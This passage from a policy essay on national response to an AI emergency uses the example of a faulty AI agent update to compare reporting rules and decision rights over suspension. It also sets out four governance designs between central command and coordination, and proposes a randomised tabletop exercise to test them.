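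The hospital reports the fault to a regional health office, which tells the health ministry, which tells a committee of ministries, which contacts the developer. If each of these four steps takes 45 minutes, the escalation takes three hours and the harm grows eightfold, to 80 units. With a single 45-minute step, the harm would reach only about 17 units. The value of speed depends heavily on how fast the harm grows. If it doubled once a day, the same three hours would add only 9 per cent, and a government could accept the delay of going through the committee. The harm also cannot keep doubling for long, because the update eventually reaches every user. A developer that took the full 24 hours allowed under Ortega's proposal would probably report the fault after the worst had happened.

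Reporting rules may miss an AI emergency because each organisation sees only its own small problem. Gomez and colleagues note that California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage, and does not require anyone to add related incidents together. European rules for financial firms do require this when incidents share a root cause, and one of the team's eight criteria does the same for AI. A few lost transfers, some late wages and an unrepaired power line look trivial until somebody sees that the same AI agent caused them all. Whoever is responsible for spotting such links needs reports from every sector, but not the power to command any of them.

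British law may not fill this gap soon. The Prime Minister's Office says that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require essential services such as health and energy to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the final law covers only attacks, the hospital might have no duty to tell anyone about a faulty update.

The table sorts the four main decisions in the response by who holds the necessary information and whether the choice binds other organisations. The sorting is an original synthesis of evidence from other kinds of crisis, and nobody has tested it on an AI emergency.

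| Decision | Who holds the information | Does it bind others? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to manual work | Each hospital, payment firm or power company | Usually little | That organisation, without asking permission |
| Suspend the agent | The developer knows how, and the users know what they would lose | Yes, every user | The developer at first, or the lead if it refuses or users disagree |
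| Find the cause | The developer and the users each hold part | No | Several teams working separately on shared raw data |
| Inform the public | The developer, the users and local responders | Yes, if it tells people what to do | The lead for the national account, and anyone for an urgent warning to their own users |

An organisation's switch to manual work sometimes affects others. A payment firm that stops its automatic transfers may delay wages at hundreds of other companies. It should still be free to switch, since it can see its own errors, but it should tell the central desk at once so that the other companies can prepare.

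The hardest decision is whether to suspend the agent. Suppose the lead can suspend it now or wait three hours for the developer to confirm the cause. If the agent is at fault, waiting lets the harm grow from 10 units to 80, an increase of 70. Suspending it for those three hours causes 28 units of harm whether or not it is at fault, because everyone loses a service they rely on. The lead should therefore suspend it if the chance that it is at fault is above 28/70, or 40 per cent. If users have practised working without the agent, so that suspension causes only 7 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. The lead therefore needs much less evidence before acting if, for example, hospitals can manage on paper. In this case local preparation makes central authority more useful, although the two are usually presented as rivals.

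The developer may decide what to do before any official does. It can check its own records and restore the previous version, which might stop the harm without suspending the service. But like BP in the Gulf, it has reasons to play the problem down, and it may hesitate if it has promised customers uninterrupted service. The lead's power to order a suspension would matter mainly in those cases, though it may speed up a voluntary decision even if the lead never uses it. No such power exists in Britain, so the lead could only ask the developer to suspend the service or advise the hospitals and firms to disconnect.

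Diagnosis needs someone who can make the developer and the users release their records, though that person need not be a commander. The lead can also set a deadline for each team's next estimate. If two teams disagree about whether the update caused the fault, the quickest test may be to restore the old version in one hospital and see whether the fault stops.

Public information needs more central direction, because conflicting instructions can cause harm. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports a warning from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre that people use AI tools after terrorist attacks and similar crises to spread disinformation and incite violence. Rival accounts of the failure, including claims of a foreign attack, could circulate long before anyone knew the cause. The lead should therefore make an early statement,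 even if much is still uncertain. A hospital that has lost patient transfers should not have to wait for that statement before phoning the patients.

### Four designs between the extremes

Most of the workable arrangements lie between one commander and a network of equals.

| Design | What happens in the example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A lead with a few reserved powers | Users fall back on their own, and the lead orders a suspension only if necessary | The crisis needs a power that is not on the list |
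| A coordinating body without operations | It notices the common fault and brings the parties together | Nobody can settle a dispute over suspension |
| Powers delegated in advance | Users and the developer act as soon as agreed warning signs appear | The signs mislead, or the parties act at cross purposes |
| A lead that changes with the type of crisis | The health, finance or energy authority takes charge | The authorities argue over what type of crisis it is |

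Under the first design, the reserved powers would be those needed in the example: demanding data, briefly suspending a model, settling disputes between sectors and issuing the national account of events. Chatham House lists similar powers. A government could misuse them, for example by switching off a service its critics relied on, so a suspension order should probably lapse after a day or two unless a court or parliament renews it. A short list of powers is easier to practise and supervise than a general power to take charge. But the list may turn out to be wrong, and a government that keeps adding to it will end up with centralised command.

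A coordinating body that runs no operations has no stake in any sector, which should help it judge fairly. But the UN's Ebola mission, which lacked enough medical expertise of its own, struggled to coordinate the agencies. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, coordination rarely changed the outcome. Such a body might still be enough in the example, because most developers would want to stop a fault that was losing wage payments. It would fail if the developer denied the fault or the users could not agree.

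The third design is the fastest. Chatham House recommends that developers build in *circuit breakers*, which interrupt a model when its output meets certain conditions, and *kill switches*, which shut it down or pause it. A developer could also commit to restoring the previous version whenever users in two sectors report the same fault within an hour. However, an attacker who knew the rule could trigger it with false reports, and a trigger based on the wrong measure can cause an excessive response, as WHO's pandemic phases did in 2009. Delegated powers should therefore cover steps that are reversible and cause little disruption, such as restoring the previous version, while someone who can weigh the effects should decide on a long shutdown.

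Choosing the lead by type of crisis makes good use of existing institutions. If someone used an AI model to create a dangerous virus, the health authorities would have the laboratories and hospital contacts, and a general AI lead would mostly get in their way. British ministries already lead by subject. But the faulty agent has no obvious type, because a single technical cause affects health, finance and energy. An aircraft carrier's captain can approve a change in who leads, but ministries may spend the first hour debating it. The design therefore needs a default lead who acts until the ministries agree, as Australia's emergency agency does for novel hazards.

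Governments can combine these designs, and the example suggests one way to do so. Users and developers would have standing permission to take reversible steps, and one default lead would hold the few powers that bind everybody. If the crisis were of a familiar type, the ministry that knows it would take over. The coordinating body would be the lead's staff, since the same reports would show both whether a common fault exists and whether anyone needs to use the lead's powers. This argument rests on one invented case and on evidence about fires, floods and epidemics, so its details could easily be wrong.

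### An exercise that could separate them

Most existing exercises do not compare crisis-management structures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Because every run put the same kind of committee at the top, the exercise can show what such a committee worries about, but not whether another arrangement would have acted sooner.

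A better exercise would give many teams the same faulty agent and randomly assign each team one of the four designs. The teams would include officials, hospital managers, bank staff and engineers from developers. Organisers would give each player only the facts their real counterpart would have, and a hidden clock would add up the harm until the team stopped it. Each team would face, in random order, four situations chosen because the designs should perform differently in them.

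- The users disagree about suspending the agent. A lead with reserved powers should do best and a coordinating body worst.
- Nobody can reach the lead for the first hour. Teams with powers delegated in advance should lose the least time.
- The early evidence wrongly blames the agent for a network failure. Teams with automatic triggers should cause the most needless harm.
- The fault looks like a cyber attack and turns out to be mainly a danger to patients. A lead that changes with the type of crisis should be slow unless the handover works.

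If one design did best in all four situations, a government could choose it with some confidence. If each design did best where expected, the choice would depend on which situation officials thought most likely. The most informative result would be for a design to fail where it was expected to do well.

If results from teams under the same design typically vary by about one doubling of harm, the organisers would need about 16 teams for each design, or 64 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one doubling between two designs. They could start with the two most promising designs and 32 teams. They should also record who actually contacted whom, because teams in the ELICIT experiments drifted towards the same pattern whatever their official structure. Some teams should consist of people who already know one another and others of strangers, because trust also affected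 the results in those experiments.

Players in an exercise have no careers at risk, so they will probably share bad news more readily than officials would in a real crisis. The organisers could reduce this difference by telling players that a panel, including a journalist, will question them afterwards about their decisions. The prospect of questioning might create some of the caution that slows real responses, though it would not reproduce the fear of a public inquiry.

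A much cheaper test should come first. A government could call the emergency number of a widely used AI service's developer at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone authorised to suspend the service.
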